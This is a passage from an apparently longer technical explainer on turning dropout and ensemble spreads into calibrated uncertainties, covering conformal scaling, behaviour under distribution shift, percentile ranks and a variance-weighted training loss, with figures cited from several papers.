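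The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) credits Papadopoulos and colleagues with early work on this scaling and explains why the method divides by expected accuracy. An error of 5 minutes is more surprising on an order that looked easy than on one that looked hard. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) scales by the dropout standard deviation in models that simulate physical systems. Its intervals are wider near heat sources and narrower in smooth regions, while unscaled conformal intervals have the same width everywhere.

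The guarantee applies to all orders as a whole and may fail for some of them. In the example with easy and hard orders, q is about 3.3 if the errors follow bell curves. The easy orders get a window of plus or minus 3.3 minutes, which contains the true time for 90% of them. The hard orders get plus or minus 30 minutes, when 12 would be enough. Overall coverage is still 95%. Because q is another single multiplier, the widths rank the orders the same way the spreads do and have the same fault as before. Fitting q separately within bands of spread would help, but each band needs enough deliveries of its own.

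Very small spreads are a problem because they produce very large ratios. *Uncertainty quantification via conformal prediction in data assimilation* (2026) omits the scaling for rainfall, which is zero at many points on the map. *Data-Driven Modeling of Molten Chloride Corrosion Using Static Test Data* (2026) adds the median spread to every spread, so a prediction on which all the models agree exactly still gets an interval half as wide as one with the median spread. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) warns that an added constant much larger than the spreads makes the intervals almost equal in width, which removes the reason for using the spread.

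Another version takes intervals from the percentiles of the dropout samples. *Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization* (2026) tries a series of nominal levels on held-out data and keeps the one that gives the desired coverage. To get 90% coverage, for example, it might have to use the samples' 98% interval. This can't work if the true values often lie outside all the samples.

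### When conditions change

All these maps assume that a given spread will keep corresponding to the same size of error. Suppose snow doubles every error but leaves the spreads unchanged. The multiplier and isotonic regression still give the old uncertainties, which are now half as large as they should be. If the errors are normally distributed and the spreads are proportional to their standard deviations, the conformal 95% intervals contain only 67% of the true delivery times. The conformal guarantee doesn't apply here because snowy deliveries aren't exchangeable with the summer ones in the fitting set.

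If the spreads do grow, the scaled uncertainties from the multiplier and the conformal intervals grow in proportion, but the output of isotonic regression usually stays flat beyond the largest spread in its fitting set. With the map in the table above, an order with a spread of 40 minutes would get a stated uncertainty of 10 minutes.

Scaling also can't make a spread respond to unfamiliar inputs if it didn't already. When Laves and colleagues showed images of breast tissue to a network trained on hand scans, its scaled uncertainties rose only slightly. An ensemble of five networks reacted more strongly. Khan and Misri tried their separate temperatures on 33 versions of Laya. Calibration improved for 31 when the fitting and test questions came from the same collections, but for only 21 when the test questions came from a collection left out of the fit.

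The dispatcher's best protection is to keep checking z-scores on recent deliveries and refit when they drift. After the first snowfall, the multiplier has an advantage because the dispatcher can roughly re-estimate it from 50 deliveries.

### A percentile is still a rank

*Application of deep learning towards automated electromyographic wave classification for neuromonitoring* uses the word "calibrated" for converting a dropout spread into its percentile among the spreads of training cases. The researchers fitted the bell curves for this conversion to 330 randomly chosen training signals, without needing to know whether the predictions for those signals were right.

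If the new signals have about the same spreads as the training signals, their percentiles average about 0.5, whatever the model's accuracy. A reader who took 0.5 as a 50% chance of error would greatly overestimate the risk, because the network identified the wrong nerve in about 4% of test signals.

The percentile can still help choose which signals a surgeon should check, because wrong answers tended to have higher percentiles, although the paper describes the separation as moderate. Because each class has its own curve, percentiles may also rank signals differently from the raw spread. To get a probability of error, the researchers could group held-out signals by percentile and measure the error rate in each group, or fit an isotonic map to the same data.

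### Training a network on its own spread

Seo, Seo and Han made the spread part of training in *Learning for Single-Shot Confidence Calibration in Deep Neural Networks through Stochastic Inferences*. Variance across repeated runs had tracked accuracy in their experiments, but repeated runs are slow, so they wanted a network whose output from a single run would be calibrated.

During training, they ran each image five times and converted the variance into a number α between 0 and 1. The loss for that image was

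(1 − α) · (loss against the correct label) + α · (loss against equal probabilities for all classes).

When the runs agree, α is small and the network learns the label as usual. When they disagree, the second term pushes the network to spread its probability more evenly. The variance determines which images this affects, and no held-out set is needed.

Seo and colleagues tested four network designs on two datasets of small images, and calibration improved in seven of the eight combinations. The largest change was for VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, where the expected calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.053 and accuracy rose from 46.6% to 48.0%. When they applied the same push to every image instead of weighting it by variance, the calibration error averaged 0.226 across five strengths of the push.

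They also compared the method with fitting a temperature after training, and the results show why the temperature must be fitted to data not used for training. When they fitted it to the images VGG-16 had trained on, the calibration error was 0.358, slightly worse than with no correction. When they trained on 90% of the images and fitted the temperature to the other 10%, the error was 0.028. The held-out temperature gave better calibration than the new loss in six of the eight combinations, but the new loss gave higher accuracy in all eight, by 1.2 to 5.6 percentage points, because the network could train on every image. The new loss does not guarantee that its probabilities are right, so a user still has to test them on held-out data.
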